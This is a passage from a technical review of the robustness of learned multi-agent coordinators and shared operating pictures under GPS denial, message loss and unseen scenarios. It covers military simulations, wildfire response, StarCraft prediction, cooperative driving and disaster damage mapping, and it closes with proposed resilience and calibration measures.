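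The methods also weren't retrained at the shorter ranges, so the zeros at 3 pixels could mean either that the policies are brittle or that no policy could win with so short a view. The second seems quite possible, because the friendly units win by shooting at melee enemies and backing away, and an agent with a 3-pixel view sees an enemy only when it is almost in contact.

### Denied GPS

For GPS, the policies that Sur and colleagues trained without it make it possible to split the loss in two. Let $y_{\text{GPS}}$ be the win rate with GPS, $y_{\text{denied}}$ the win rate of the same policy after losing it, and $c$ the retrained ceiling. Then

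$$y_{\text{GPS}} - y_{\text{denied}} = (y_{\text{GPS}} - c) + (c - y_{\text{denied}}).$$

The first bracket is the performance lost to missing GPS, even when the policy has trained without it. The second is the performance lost because training and test conditions differ.

| Scenario | With GPS | Denied | Retrained ceiling | Total loss | Missing GPS | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-Ground Recon | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
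| Withdrawing Attack | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| TigerClaw | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.15 |

In TigerClaw, as in Air-Ground Recon, nearly all of the loss is therefore due to mismatch, which a developer could probably avoid by denying GPS in some training episodes. The −0.01 means only that the retrained policy did slightly better than the original. In Withdrawing Attack, the whole loss looks unavoidable, and Sur and colleagues present the result as a success because their method matches its upper bound without retraining.

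But this split assumes that 0.70 is the best agents can do in Withdrawing Attack without GPS. If a better training run without GPS had reached 0.80, 0.10 of the loss would move from the missing GPS to the mismatch. Such a run may be possible. Sur and colleagues added GPS to the simulator, and in the earlier study by Yu and colleagues, plain QMIX won 99.8% of training episodes in this scenario, apparently without any position input. The comparison isn't exact, because the two studies used different settings.

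Sur and colleagues also tested partial denial, in which some agents keep GPS. This helped in two of the three scenarios, though they say their method can mitigate the degradation in all three even if only one agent has GPS. In Withdrawing Attack, one agent with GPS raised the win rate from 0.70 to 0.83. In TigerClaw, the rate rose from 0.73 to 0.85 when the helicopter and scout platoons kept GPS. In Air-Ground Recon, it was 0.68 whether or not the scout kept GPS. That fits the split above. If the ground units struggle because their own inputs now contain unfamiliar zeros, a teammate's correct position doesn't remove those zeros.

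The test covers only the COP method, so we can't tell whether the picture helps. Losing GPS might hurt plain QMIX more or less than it hurts the COP method.

### Lost messages

The 2024 paper's discussion of results lists "communication denial (fog)" among the conditions its method withstands, but the fog experiment shortens sight ranges and leaves the radio links working normally. The paper gives no win rates for agents whose messages are jammed.

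The nearest evidence is Yu and colleagues' test without messages, which cost about 20 points on one laydown of Withdrawing Attack and little on the scouting maps. The small loss on the scouting maps doesn't show robustness to jamming, because the agents knew the initial state. Let $r_0$ be the enemy's initial position relative to an agent, $d_{\text{own}}$ the distance and direction that the agent has moved since, and $d_{\text{enemy}}$ the same for the enemy. The enemy's relative position is now

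$$r_t = r_0 - d_{\text{own}} + d_{\text{enemy}}.$$

The agent has $r_0$ from the start and can work out $d_{\text{own}}$ from its own moves. If the enemy stays put, $d_{\text{enemy}}$ is zero and the agent needs no messages. If the enemy moves half a pixel per step and the agent receives no messages, its estimate of the enemy's position can be off by 30 pixels after 60 steps, which is more than three times its sight range on these maps. Losing messages hurt in Withdrawing Attack, where the enemy does move.

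Any training episode in which these agents spread out beyond communication range also gave them some practice at acting without messages.

*UC-PSRO* tests drone swarms while cutting up to 75% of their communication links at random. Agents trained with working links reached the objective in 27% of trials with all links up and 35% with most of them down. For agents trained with broken links, the rates were 35% and 62%. Both groups did better with most links down, although success rates varied by about 30 points across the five training runs. Every agent is told the direction and distance of the objective, and a hand-written controller that heads for it while steering away from threats and teammates succeeded every time, at every level of link loss. Because such a simple rule can solve the task, the task is a poor test of how much a policy depends on its messages.

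### Recent tests of learned communication under loss

*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, calls imperfect communication an important but less studied part of the field. Several recent papers test conditions absent from training, but none uses a common operating picture.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) reports the clearest failure, in small simulated games. In a game of tag, agents trained on a perfect channel scored 75.9 on that channel, but 19.5, 10.9 and 1.5 under increasingly heavy message loss that depended on the distance between agents. Agents trained with a random 20% of messages missing scored 70.3 on the perfect channel and 68.7 under the heaviest loss, even though they had never encountered that pattern of loss.

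The quality of the channel should not affect agents that trained without any communication, yet they scored 5.2 when it was perfect and 71.2 when it lost the most. This is probably because the test fed them messages they had never learned to read, which made the perfect channel the unfamiliar condition. If so, 71.2 is roughly the best score agents can get at tag with almost no messages. Of the 74.4 points that the first group lost, only 4.7 would then be due to missing information and 69.7 to the mismatch between training and test conditions. The exact split means little because all of these scores have standard deviations about as large as the scores themselves, but the first group's fall to 1.5 is too large to dismiss.

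Training with light message loss isn't always enough to prepare agents for heavy loss. In a second game from the same experiments, the scores of agents trained with 20% of messages missing fell from −6.8 to −27.3 under the heaviest loss, while the scores of those trained with 50% missing fell from −6.6 to −7.7. In a third game, agents trained with 80% missing scored 38.0 on a perfect channel, compared with 54.4 for those trained with 20% missing. A developer therefore has to guess how bad the channel will be when choosing how much loss to train with.

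A system can also fill gaps in its information when they occur, instead of training on such losses. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) give each agent a network that predicts what its teammates would have reported, which is close in purpose to a learned picture. They trained it only with full communication and tested it at levels from full to none. In one task, the first agent sees the target but not its own position, and the second sees both agents' positions but not the target. With a standard predictor, the return fell from −24.4 with all messages to −35.9 with one in five, and to −102.6 with none. A few messages preserved most of the performance, presumably because each one corrects the error that has built up since the last.

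Kafadar and colleagues then changed what the predictor learns from. Their version multiplies the prediction loss at each step by a weight proportional to

$$\max(0,\ 1 + \lambda \hat{A}_t),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average, and $\lambda$ is 1. A step with an advantage of 0.5 counts three times as much as one with −0.5, and a step with −1 or less doesn't count at all. With this weighting, the return without any messages was −37.5 instead of −102.6. If the weighting is responsible, the predictor's average error matters less than whether it is accurate in the situations that a good policy reaches. The two versions also trained with different batch sizes, however, so the weighting may not explain the whole gap.

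Scores on two of their five tasks barely changed without messages. In one of these, a stationary speaker sees the target and a listener has to reach it without seeing it, so it is surprising that a total blackout barely changed the score. Either the listener still had some information about the target, much as Yu and colleagues' agents had the initial state, or the policy had never learned to use the speaker's messages.

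An agent can also keep following its last plan when messages stop. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (Koirala and Campbell, 2026), each robot plans a short sequence of moves and revises it whenever messages arrive. Messages matter in this task, since 97% of robots reached their goals with them, compared with 31% for a version without communication. In the paper's illustrated runs, all four robots reached their goals when messages were off 75% of the time, but only one did when they were off 95% of the time. If the interruptions are scattered at random, messages arrive on average every 4 steps in the first case and every 20 in the second. One long blackout would be a much harder test than many short ones of the same total length.

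Koirala and Campbell attribute this robustness purely to how the robots plan when deployed, because training included no dropouts. That seems overstated. One term of their training loss teaches the same network to generate moves with a "no message" input, so the policy had practised acting without messages, though not losing them partway through an episode.

Late messages are a different problem from lost ones, because the receiver gets familiar-looking input that describes the past. *CoDe* (2025) tested this on the Air-Ground Recon map with agents that had trained without delay. When no new message had arrived, agents could use the most recent one they had. These are the win rates in percent:

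| Method | 3 steps late | 5 steps late |
|---|---|---|
| CoDe | 59.3 | 49.8 |
| T2MAC | 55.3 | 43.5 |
| NDQ | 52.0 | 46.7 |
| TarMAC | 47.2 | 39.5 |
| MAIC | 26.2 | 25.1 |

CoDe's lead on this map is smaller than the 8-to-9-point spread of its results. Its agents send a summary of what they intend to do next as well as what they have observed, and the receiver gives more weight to recent messages that fit its own intentions. With delays that varied around 3 steps, CoDe won 62.1% of episodes, compared with 35.6% without the weighting by intention and 58.5% without the weighting by age. A late report can mislead even when the enemy stands still, because the sender observes the enemy's position relative to its own and may have moved by the time the report arrives.

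## Do other learned coordinators and predictors fail in the same way?

Learned systems for wildfire response, cooperative driving and disaster mapping also tend to do much worse in places they were not trained on, but there are exceptions. One firefighting coordinator kept most of its advantage on two new maps, and a StarCraft II predictor stayed accurate about its own side on a new map but did badly on the enemy.

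### Aerial firefighting with perfect information

*Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) trained networks to coordinate ten aircraft against a wildfire in a simulator from the German Aerospace Center. Five are seaplanes, which carry 1,300 kg of water each but need a long stretch of open water to refill. The other five are electric aircraft that take off vertically. They carry only 360 kg each and fly for 27 minutes on a charge, but they can refill from ponds close to the fire.

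Every ten minutes, the coordinator assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. A tactic determines what to protect (such as homes, water sources or flammable vegetation), how to follow the fire and how to drop the water. Each aircraft then picks its own target. An episode ends when the fire goes out or leaves the 10 × 10 km map, or after 24 hours.

The coordinator has perfect information. Its 69 exact inputs include the weather, the extent of the fire and the position of every aircraft, so it doesn't have to infer the operating picture or depend on messages that might be lost. If it fails in a new scenario, the cause is therefore its policy. The QMIX agents that Yu and colleagues gave the true state were in a similar position, and they too won far less often on the harder new laydowns.

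The effectiveness score runs from −1 to 1:

$$E = 1 - D - X.$$

$D$ is the average of four kinds of damage (burnt area, its cost, emissions and deaths), each as a fraction of the maximum possible in that scenario. $X$ is 1 if the fire leaves the map and 0 otherwise. The mean score is therefore the share of fires that stay on the map minus the mean damage. Deaths hardly affect the score. The maximum number of deaths for Palisades is the whole population of 300,000, so a hundred deaths lower the score by less than 0.0001.

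One coordinator trained on Palisades, a Californian coastal town that had a catastrophic wildfire in January 2025. Another trained on a hypothetical town in the Pyrenees, where fires are much harder to contain. A third trained on both scenarios at once. Each had 150,000 training episodes in total. Çetinkaya and colleagues then froze the networks and ran every policy on the same 1,000 fires per scenario. They also tested random tactics and a fixed rule, under which the electric aircraft protect water sources and the seaplanes protect urban areas. No coordinator had trained on the last scenario, the Aegean island of Salamis. These are the mean scores:

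| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The Palisades coordinator transferred badly. In Pyrenees, it scored about the same as random tactics and significantly worse than the fixed rule. In Salamis, it scored worse than random tactics.

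The Pyrenees coordinator transferred much better. In Palisades, it kept about three quarters of the specialist's lead over random tactics. Çetinkaya and colleagues' paired test of the gap between these two coordinators gives p = 0.0012, although they call the gap insignificant at one point. The gap also matters in practice, because 4.5% of fires escaped under the Pyrenees coordinator and 1.9% under the specialist.

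Training on both scenarios gave a coordinator that matched each specialist and had the best score in Salamis. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes from one unseen scenario in one simulator. Nobody trained a coordinator on Salamis, so we don't know how far the score of 0.824 is from what a policy could achieve there.

The researchers also seem to have trained each coordinator only once, so the ranking might change with retraining. The gap between 0.824 and 0.381 in Salamis would probably remain, but the jointly trained coordinator's average lead of 0.015 over the Pyrenees coordinator across the two training scenarios might not.

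### Why did transfer work in only one direction?

Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades is too easy for a coordinator to learn good tactics from, since random tactics already contain 87.9% of its fires within the map. The learning curves fit this explanation. The Palisades coordinator levelled off after about 50,000 episodes, when it had few failures left to learn from, while the Pyrenees coordinator kept improving until about 110,000. But training raised the share of contained fires by about ten percentage points in both scenarios, from 87.9% to 98.1% in Palisades and from 5.5% to 15.5% in Pyrenees, so better tactics helped about as often in the easy scenario as in the hard one.

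Deng and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the good transfer from Withdrawing Attack, but not all of their methods fitted the pattern. The idea that training transfers from hard scenarios to easy ones is still a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from only two single-scenario coordinators and three maps.

The coordinator's inputs may also contribute to the failures. Of the 69 inputs, 34 are map coordinates, and the same coordinates correspond to different terrain on another map. Three more identify the scenario, with one set to 1 and the other two set to 0. When a coordinator trains only on Palisades, the Pyrenees input is always 0, so the weights attached to it stay untrained, like those of the unused GPS marker discussed earlier. There were only two training scenarios, so the third input is presumably for Salamis. If so, its weights were untrained in all three coordinators.

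These problems can't explain the asymmetry by themselves, because they also affect the Pyrenees coordinator in Palisades. But untrained weights disturb a network arbitrarily, which could reduce one coordinator's performance more than another's. Repeating the tests without the scenario inputs would show how much those inputs affect the results.

### Ignition point, weather and training order

In the main experiments, each fire starts at a random point within a 4 km² region. Çetinkaya and colleagues also trained a Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always start at the centre of this region. It scored 0.927 on fires that started there and −0.069 on fires that started at varied points.

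This looks like an almost total failure to generalise, but most of the drop has another cause. The ordinary Pyrenees coordinator, which trained on varied points, scores only 0.017 on them. With that score as the retrained ceiling, the loss splits as in the GPS tests:

$$0.927 - (-0.069) = \underbrace{(0.927 - 0.017)}_{\text{harder fires}} + \underbrace{(0.017 + 0.069)}_{\text{mismatch}} = 0.910 + 0.086.$$

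The central fire is much easier than most, and training only on it accounts for less than a tenth of the drop. Still, 0.086 is a lot in this scenario, where the ordinary coordinator beats random tactics by 0.139.

The weather tests need a similar correction. Çetinkaya and colleagues simulated adverse weather by raising the temperature by 5 °C, lowering the humidity by 10 percentage points and strengthening the wind by 20%, without retraining the coordinators. In Palisades, the three coordinators' scores fell from 0.94–0.97 to 0.33–0.38, while the fixed rule fell from 0.853 to 0.148 and random tactics from 0.860 to 0.116. The researchers link the coordinators' decline to the absence of such weather from training, but the two untrained baselines lost more, so most of the decline probably comes from harder fires.

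Difficulty also determines how well a test can distinguish between policies. In Palisades, every policy, including random tactics, scored 0.995 or 0.996 in mild weather. In adverse weather, the jointly trained coordinator beat the better baseline by 0.232, twice its lead in normal weather. In Pyrenees, adverse weather overwhelmed the aircraft under every policy and cut the coordinator's lead from 0.106 to 0.039.

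Training order also mattered. A coordinator that trained for 75,000 episodes on Palisades and then 75,000 on Pyrenees scored 0.941 on Palisades and −0.006 on Pyrenees, while one that trained on both at once scored 0.973 and 0.018. The Palisades training seems to have left no lasting benefit, since the coordinator that never trained there scored 0.943 on Palisades. A coordinator that trained for 25,000 episodes on Palisades and then 125,000 on Pyrenees scored 0.948 and 0.015.

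This is probably because the network forgets the first scenario while it trains on the second. If the same happens with a learned picture, a developer who wants it to work when GPS is denied should mix GPS-denied episodes in throughout training instead of adding them in a block. The COP studies did not test this.

### Predicting enemy positions on a new StarCraft map

Because the firefighting coordinator always has exact inputs, its results don't show how errors in a learned picture change on a new map. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Its system, StarWM, is a language model fine-tuned on recordings of the full game, including its economy and construction. StarWM takes a text description of what one player observes and the player's planned actions, and predicts what the player will observe five seconds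 later. This differs from a common operating picture, which also has to place enemies that nobody can see.

The training data came from a set of 100 games on a map called Flat64, against the built-in AI at difficulty levels 6 and 7. For the transfer test, the researchers recorded five games on another map, Flat128, against the AI at level 5, and ran StarWM on them without retraining. They compared StarWM with a baseline that copies the current observation as its prediction.

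They measure position error by matching predicted units to real units of the same type in the way that minimises the total distance. Each missing or invented unit counts as an error of 90.5, the diagonal of the training map, so a few invented units can outweigh many small position errors. In the table, lower is better except for the production queue.

| Measure | Flat64, copying | Flat64, StarWM | Flat128, copying | Flat128, StarWM |
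|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals, relative error | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Gas, relative error | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Production queue, F1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Production progress, error in points | 24.81 | 0.43 | 26.16 | 0.35 |
| Own health, error in points | 4.81 | 4.15 | 2.07 | 1.85 |
| Enemy health, error in points | 9.15 | 7.90 | 14.48 | 11.88 |
| Own positions, error | 8.37 | 3.46 | 5.29 | 2.55 |
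| Enemy positions, error | 16.13 | 18.09 | 18.23 | 22.02 |

The raw errors on the two maps are not directly comparable because the games differ, but StarWM can be fairly compared with copying on each map. For its own side's positions, StarWM's error was 59% below copying on the old map and 52% below on the new one. For enemy positions, it was 12% above copying on the old map and 21% above on the new one. StarWM kept most of its advantage in predicting its own side's positions, but got worse relative to copying at predicting the enemy's. Its enemy health scores look better, but they cover only the enemies that the researchers could match to a prediction.

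This pattern is to be expected, because mining and production follow the same rules on every map, whereas the enemy's next position depends on terrain, the opponent's plans and events out of view. Sur and colleagues' TigerClaw picture has the same weakness. A copying baseline like this one would have been useful in the COP studies too, especially in the scenarios where the enemy barely moves.

In one example, friendly units moved into an area they had not been able to observe, and StarWM predicted enemy units there that did not exist. Zhang and colleagues point out that defenders are often near enemy territory, so the prediction was a reasonable guess. On a map where the enemy defends somewhere else, the same guess could send a force to the wrong place. Sur and colleagues' hallucination penalty would not prevent this, because it applies only to units that have already died.

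Giving StarWM two earlier observations as well as the current one hardly helped it predict enemy positions. The error on the old map fell from 18.09 to 17.87, still above the error of 16.13 from copying.

Even so, the predictions may have helped a policy. A larger language model that used StarWM to check its plans won 10 of 20 games against level 5, compared with 4 of 20 without it. Part of the gain may come from the chance to reconsider each plan. In an ablation with a smaller model against level 7, reconsidering without any prediction cut the time the player lacked supply from 59% to 9%. The smaller model won only one game in 20 this way, compared with four when it used StarWM. A policy can apparently benefit from good forecasts of its own side even when its forecasts of the enemy are poor.

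The test is small, and the change of opponent may have been slight, since the scripted player that generated the recordings won 56% of its games against level 6 and 60% against level 7. That player also used the same script on both maps.

### Shared perception at an unseen intersection

Cars and roadside sensors that share their detections face a problem much like building a common operating picture, and researchers can test them on real recordings. For *UrbanIng-V2X*, Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, with two cars and two or three sensor poles at each. They labelled vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in 34 sequences of 20 seconds.

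They then trained CoBEVT, a network that merges learned features from all the sensors, in two ways. In one, they trained and tested on different sequences from the same three intersections. In the other, they held out an entire intersection for testing. The scores are average precision in percent, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of their combined volume.

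| Test | Cars and vans | Heavy vehicles | Two-wheelers | Pedestrians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known intersections | 68.7 | 37.3 | 33.0 | 13.1 | 38.2 |
| Intersection 1 held out | 59.1 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 28.9 |
| Intersection 2 held out | 40.2 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 6.0 | 19.1 |
| Intersection 3 held out | 46.0 | 29.6 | 20.5 | 3.3 | 24.6 |

The average score fell by more than a third, from 38.2 to 24.2, at intersections in the same city with the same equipment. The score for pedestrians, already the hardest to detect, fell by more than half. The low score for heavy vehicles at intersection 2 may be due to an excavator in that category that appears nowhere else.

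A smaller training set probably explains some of the loss. The network trained on 21 sequences when all three intersections were available, but on only 16 on average when one was held out. A fair comparison would use the same number of training sequences in both cases.

These results favour sharing more than those from Withdrawing Attack. At intersection 3, a car using only its own sensors scored 18.3. Sharing raw sensor data raised this to 22.8, and five methods that share learned features scored between 22.5 and 25.5. So sharing still helped in an unseen place, but learned features had only a small advantage over raw data, as in the COP study of 2024.

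When each participant detected objects separately and the system then merged their lists, the score dropped to 11.1, below that of a single car. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of working out which entries in different lists refer to the same object. Military commands that merge separate pictures into one face the same difficulty, but they have people to resolve conflicts.

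The driving task is easier than a battlefield picture in two ways. The cars know their position to within about a centimetre, so converting between reference frames causes little error. The test also leaves out any object with fewer than five laser measurements across all participants, which removes objects that none of them can see. The detectors lost a third of their performance even though they did not have to infer hidden objects.

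*V2X-DG* (2025) identifies another problem for such systems, that the number and type of cooperating participants differ between training and use, and proposes simulating unfamiliar combinations during training. The fleet never changed in the firefighting study, and the fixed-length inputs of Sur and colleagues' system make it hard to test the effect of changing it.

### Damage maps after an unseen disaster

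After a disaster, emergency services may use satellite images to map which buildings are still standing, and this map becomes part of their common operating picture. In the 2026 BRIGHT Challenge, teams trained networks to outline each building and label it as intact, damaged or destroyed, using an optical image from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

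The training data covered 14 disasters. In the first phase, the organisers scored teams on other images from those same disasters. In the final phase, they used two disasters from 2025 that were not in the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The scores are mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| System | Familiar disasters | Unseen disasters |
|---|---|---|
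| Winner of the first phase | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Best score in the phase | 0.513 | 0.182 |

Every team ranked in both phases scored lower on the unseen disasters, and the first-phase leaders' scores fell by 70% to 86%. The rank correlation between the two phases was only 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so scores on familiar disasters were a poor guide to which system would work best on a new one. The COP experiments had similar reversals in Air-Ground Recon.

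In the first phase, teams could submit up to 20 times a day and choose whatever scored best, which may have inflated their scores but can't be the main reason for the drop. The organisers' baseline used a default configuration and scored about the same on the validation images (0.185) as on the hidden ones, yet it still scored 89% lower on the unseen disasters. Some of the drop may be due to harder images, which can't be ruled out because nobody trained a network on the two new disasters to see how high it could score. The winning team had also adapted its method to the unlabelled test images, so its 0.182 is not a score for a frozen network.

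In *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Shibli, Nascetti and Ban (2026) investigated what the networks had learned from familiar disasters, using the simpler task of deciding whether an image tile contains any damaged building. They trained a linear classifier on features from four large pretrained image networks. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on damaged and undamaged tiles, so guessing gives 0.5.

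| Input and test | xView2 data | BRIGHT data |
|---|---|---|
| Images before and after, familiar disasters | 0.807 | 0.818 |
| Images before and after, unseen disaster | 0.638 | 0.568 |
| Image before only, unseen disaster | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Number of buildings only, unseen disaster | 0.629 | 0.653 |

A pre-disaster image contains no evidence of damage, yet on BRIGHT it was as useful as the pre- and post-disaster images together. The number of buildings in a tile was even more useful, because a tile with more buildings is more likely to have at least one damaged building. Shibli and colleagues took this number from human annotations, so it serves only as a diagnostic. The images may also have done poorly on BRIGHT because the classifier processed radar images with networks set up for ordinary colour images.

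Like Ellis and colleagues' open-loop policies, these controls show how well a system could do without the evidence it is supposed to use, though the full system may still use that evidence. A similar control for a learned picture would be a network that receives the time step and friendly positions but no enemy sightings. If this network places the enemy almost as accurately as the full system does, the full system's accuracy is not evidence that it tracks the enemy.

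A small amount of data from the new place can recover some of the loss. *BRIGHT* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, measures the overlap between predicted and true damage maps. The best network averaged 39.4% on disasters absent from its training data and 43.2% with a few labelled examples from each. Typical scores on the standard split were 48% to 52%. A mapping team can get such labels by inspecting some of the buildings, but a force in the field would find it much harder to learn the true positions of hidden enemies.

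## What should a measure of resilience show?

The right measure depends on what the user has to decide. Someone considering a learned system for a new area needs to know how often it is likely to win there. A commander whose units lose GPS halfway through an operation needs to know whether the system will recover and how soon. An officer using the common operating picture needs to know how far to trust the enemy positions on it.

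### Seven ways to score a win rate

Let $w_0$ be the win rate in the training condition, $w_k$ the win rate on held-out scenario $k$, and $K$ the number of such scenarios.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | $\bar w = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k w_k$ | How hard the scenarios are |
| Drop from training | $w_0 - \bar w$ | How good the system was to begin with |
| Share retained | $\bar w / w_0$ | How good the system was to begin with |
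| Worst scenario | $\min_k w_k$ | How common such scenarios are |
| Regret | $\max_m w_k^m - w_k$, over methods $m$ | Whether any method does well |
| Margin over a simple rule | $w_k - b_k$, where $b_k$ is the rule's win rate | How much better a policy could do |
| Severity curve | $w(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the severity | How other disruptions affect the system |

A small drop from training to held-out scenarios does not imply a good held-out score, since a system that always loses has a drop of zero. The two measures can even rank systems in opposite orders. In TigerClaw, MASIA won 71% of training episodes and averaged 72% on the two test laydowns, so its drop is −1 point. The COP method of Sur and colleagues went from 91% to 88.5%, a drop of 2.5 points. MASIA looks more robust by this measure, but it won about 16 fewer battles per hundred on the test laydowns.

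Comparing methods by the share of their win rate they retain can also give a different result from comparing them by the drop. In Air-Ground Recon, plain QMIX's win rate fell from 47% in training to an average of 38%, and the COP method's fell from 99% to 82%. QMIX dropped less (9 points compared with 17), but both methods kept slightly over 80% of their training win rate. Çetinkaya and colleagues call the lost performance brittleness. A report should give the absolute score alongside either measure, because a user choosing between systems cares about winning, not about how much each one has declined.

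The COP method looks much better when judged by its worst scenario than by its averages. Its lowest win rate on the eight test laydowns of the 2024 study was 54%, compared with 29% for plain QMIX, 25% for raw shared observations, and 11% for QMIX with the initial state. Sur and colleagues don't mention this advantage, but it may be the study's best argument for the method for a user who can't predict where the forces will start.

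A system's worst score tends to fall as testers add scenarios. If win rates are normally distributed across scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, the worst of three averages 8 points below the mean and the worst of twenty averages 19 points below. So worst scores are comparable only between systems tested on the same scenarios.

Regret is the gap between a system's score on a scenario and the best available method's score on it. Search programs use it to find hard cases. The COP method's largest regret was 40 points, on Test 2 of Withdrawing Attack, where the method that shares raw observations won 94% of episodes. Every other method's largest regret was higher. Average regret ranks methods in the same order as average held-out score, because the best score on each scenario is the same for every method.

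The margin over a simple rule shows whether learning was worthwhile. For example, the firefighting coordinator trained on Palisades had a positive score in Salamis, but random tactics did better. The COP studies, however, use only learned baselines. In Air-Ground Recon, a programmer could write a rule that makes the scout broadcast the enemy's position and sends the ground units there. If that rule won 99% of episodes, the same score from a neural network would be unremarkable.

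### The curve of performance against severity

A user who expects some jamming or fog, but doesn't know how much, needs win rates at several levels of severity. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), a study of simulated household robots, summarises such a curve by its stress capacity, the highest severity at which performance is still acceptable. For a win rate this is

$$\lambda^* = \sup\{\lambda : w(\lambda) \ge w_{\min}\},$$

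where $w_{\min}$ is the lowest win rate that the user would accept.

Linear interpolation between the three sight ranges tested in TigerClaw estimates the range each method needs to reach a given win rate. If the user needs to win 75% of the time, the COP method needs a range of about 16.5 pixels, raw shared observations need 20.7 and plain QMIX needs 22.4. If 65% is enough, the COP method needs 10.6 pixels and raw sharing needs 10.0, so the COP method's advantage disappears. The user has to set the threshold before seeing the curves, because otherwise a developer can pick one that favors the system.

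The robot study replaces the win rate with a margin built from several ratios, such as progress relative to the required progress and permitted rule violations relative to actual ones. It averages the lowest few ratios and subtracts 1. This average can hide a failure. If the two lowest ratios are 0.5 and 1.6, the margin is 0.05 and the robot passes, even though one ratio is half the required value.

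A performance curve can also rise again as severity increases. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers altered ship-tracking data by increasing amounts and had eight types of model classify the ships. Accuracy usually fell as the changes grew, but sometimes it jumped, occasionally to above its starting level. The direction of the change also mattered, and one model did 70% worse with a change of −1.0 than with a change of +1.0. When a curve falls and then rises again, the system may fail at severities below the highest acceptable one. Testers should therefore publish the whole curve and not call $\lambda^*$ a safe limit if the curve crosses the threshold more than once.

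### Why the picture needs its own measures

Win rate is a poor measure of how accurate the operating picture is. A policy can win with a wrong picture, as in TigerClaw, and Yu and colleagues' agents often lost on new laydowns even when they were given the true state.

The position error should cover enemies alone, in pixels or metres:

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \|\hat{x}_u - x_u\|^2},$$

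where $U$ is a set of live enemy units, $x_u$ is a unit's true position and $\hat{x}_u$ its position in the picture. A tester should calculate it once for enemies that at least one agent can see and once for those that nobody can see. The second number is the one that tells an operator whether the network adds anything to the raw sightings.

Sur and colleagues measure hallucination as the average health that the picture assigns to dead units. Suppose ten units are dead. A picture that shows one at full health and the rest at zero scores 0.1, as does one that shows all ten at 10% health. If the display hides units below half health, only the first picture puts a phantom on the screen. Counts are easier to interpret. In the flawed TigerClaw picture described earlier, for example, half of the displayed enemies were real, and the picture included two of the three live ones.

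The count should also depend on position. If the picture shows a live tank 40 pixels from its true position, the health entry is correct, but a unit that goes to the displayed position finds nothing there and may meet the tank somewhere else. For the operator, this is both a missed unit and a phantom. A tester can set a maximum distance between the displayed and true positions, such as weapon range, for a unit to count as found.

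### Does the stated uncertainty grow when the picture is wrong?

An operator can work with an inaccurate picture if it shows where it is inaccurate. The usual check is coverage, the share of units whose true position lies inside the region the picture gives for them. A well-calibrated 95% region should contain the unit 95% of the time.

Suppose the errors in each direction are normal with a standard deviation of 2 pixels in training, and the picture states this correctly. The 95% region is then a circle with a radius of $\sqrt{5.99} \times 2 \approx 4.9$ pixels. In a new scenario the real standard deviation rises to 10 pixels, but the picture still states 2. Coverage falls to

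$$1 - e^{-4.9^2/(2 \times 10^2)} \approx 0.11.$$

The circles on the screen look the same as before, but 89% of the enemies are outside them. A developer who checks calibration only in the training scenario would miss this.

A model can achieve full coverage by drawing circles that fill the map, so testers must report the size of the regions as well. It also helps to sort the units by stated uncertainty and compare the real errors of the most and least certain groups. If the two groups have similar errors, the stated uncertainty doesn't help in deciding which position to check first.

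Sur and colleagues' ellipses show only how closely the agents agree, and the spread between agents can be far smaller than their errors. Even if the two matched and the errors were normally distributed, an ellipse extending one standard deviation from its centre would contain the true position only about 39% of the time.

Let agent $i$ estimate a position as $x + b + \epsilon_i$, where $x$ is the truth, $b$ an error that all agents share and $\epsilon_i$ an error of its own. The shared error moves every estimate by the same amount, so it has no effect on the spread. With a shared error of 30 pixels and individual errors of about 2, the ellipse is tiny and in the wrong place. Another way to see the problem is to ask how many independent observers the agents are worth. If the errors of $N$ agents have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

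$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent reports would. With a correlation of 0.9, the eleven friendly units in Air-Ground Recon are worth 1.1 observers. Nobody has published the real correlation, but for copies of one network it is probably high.

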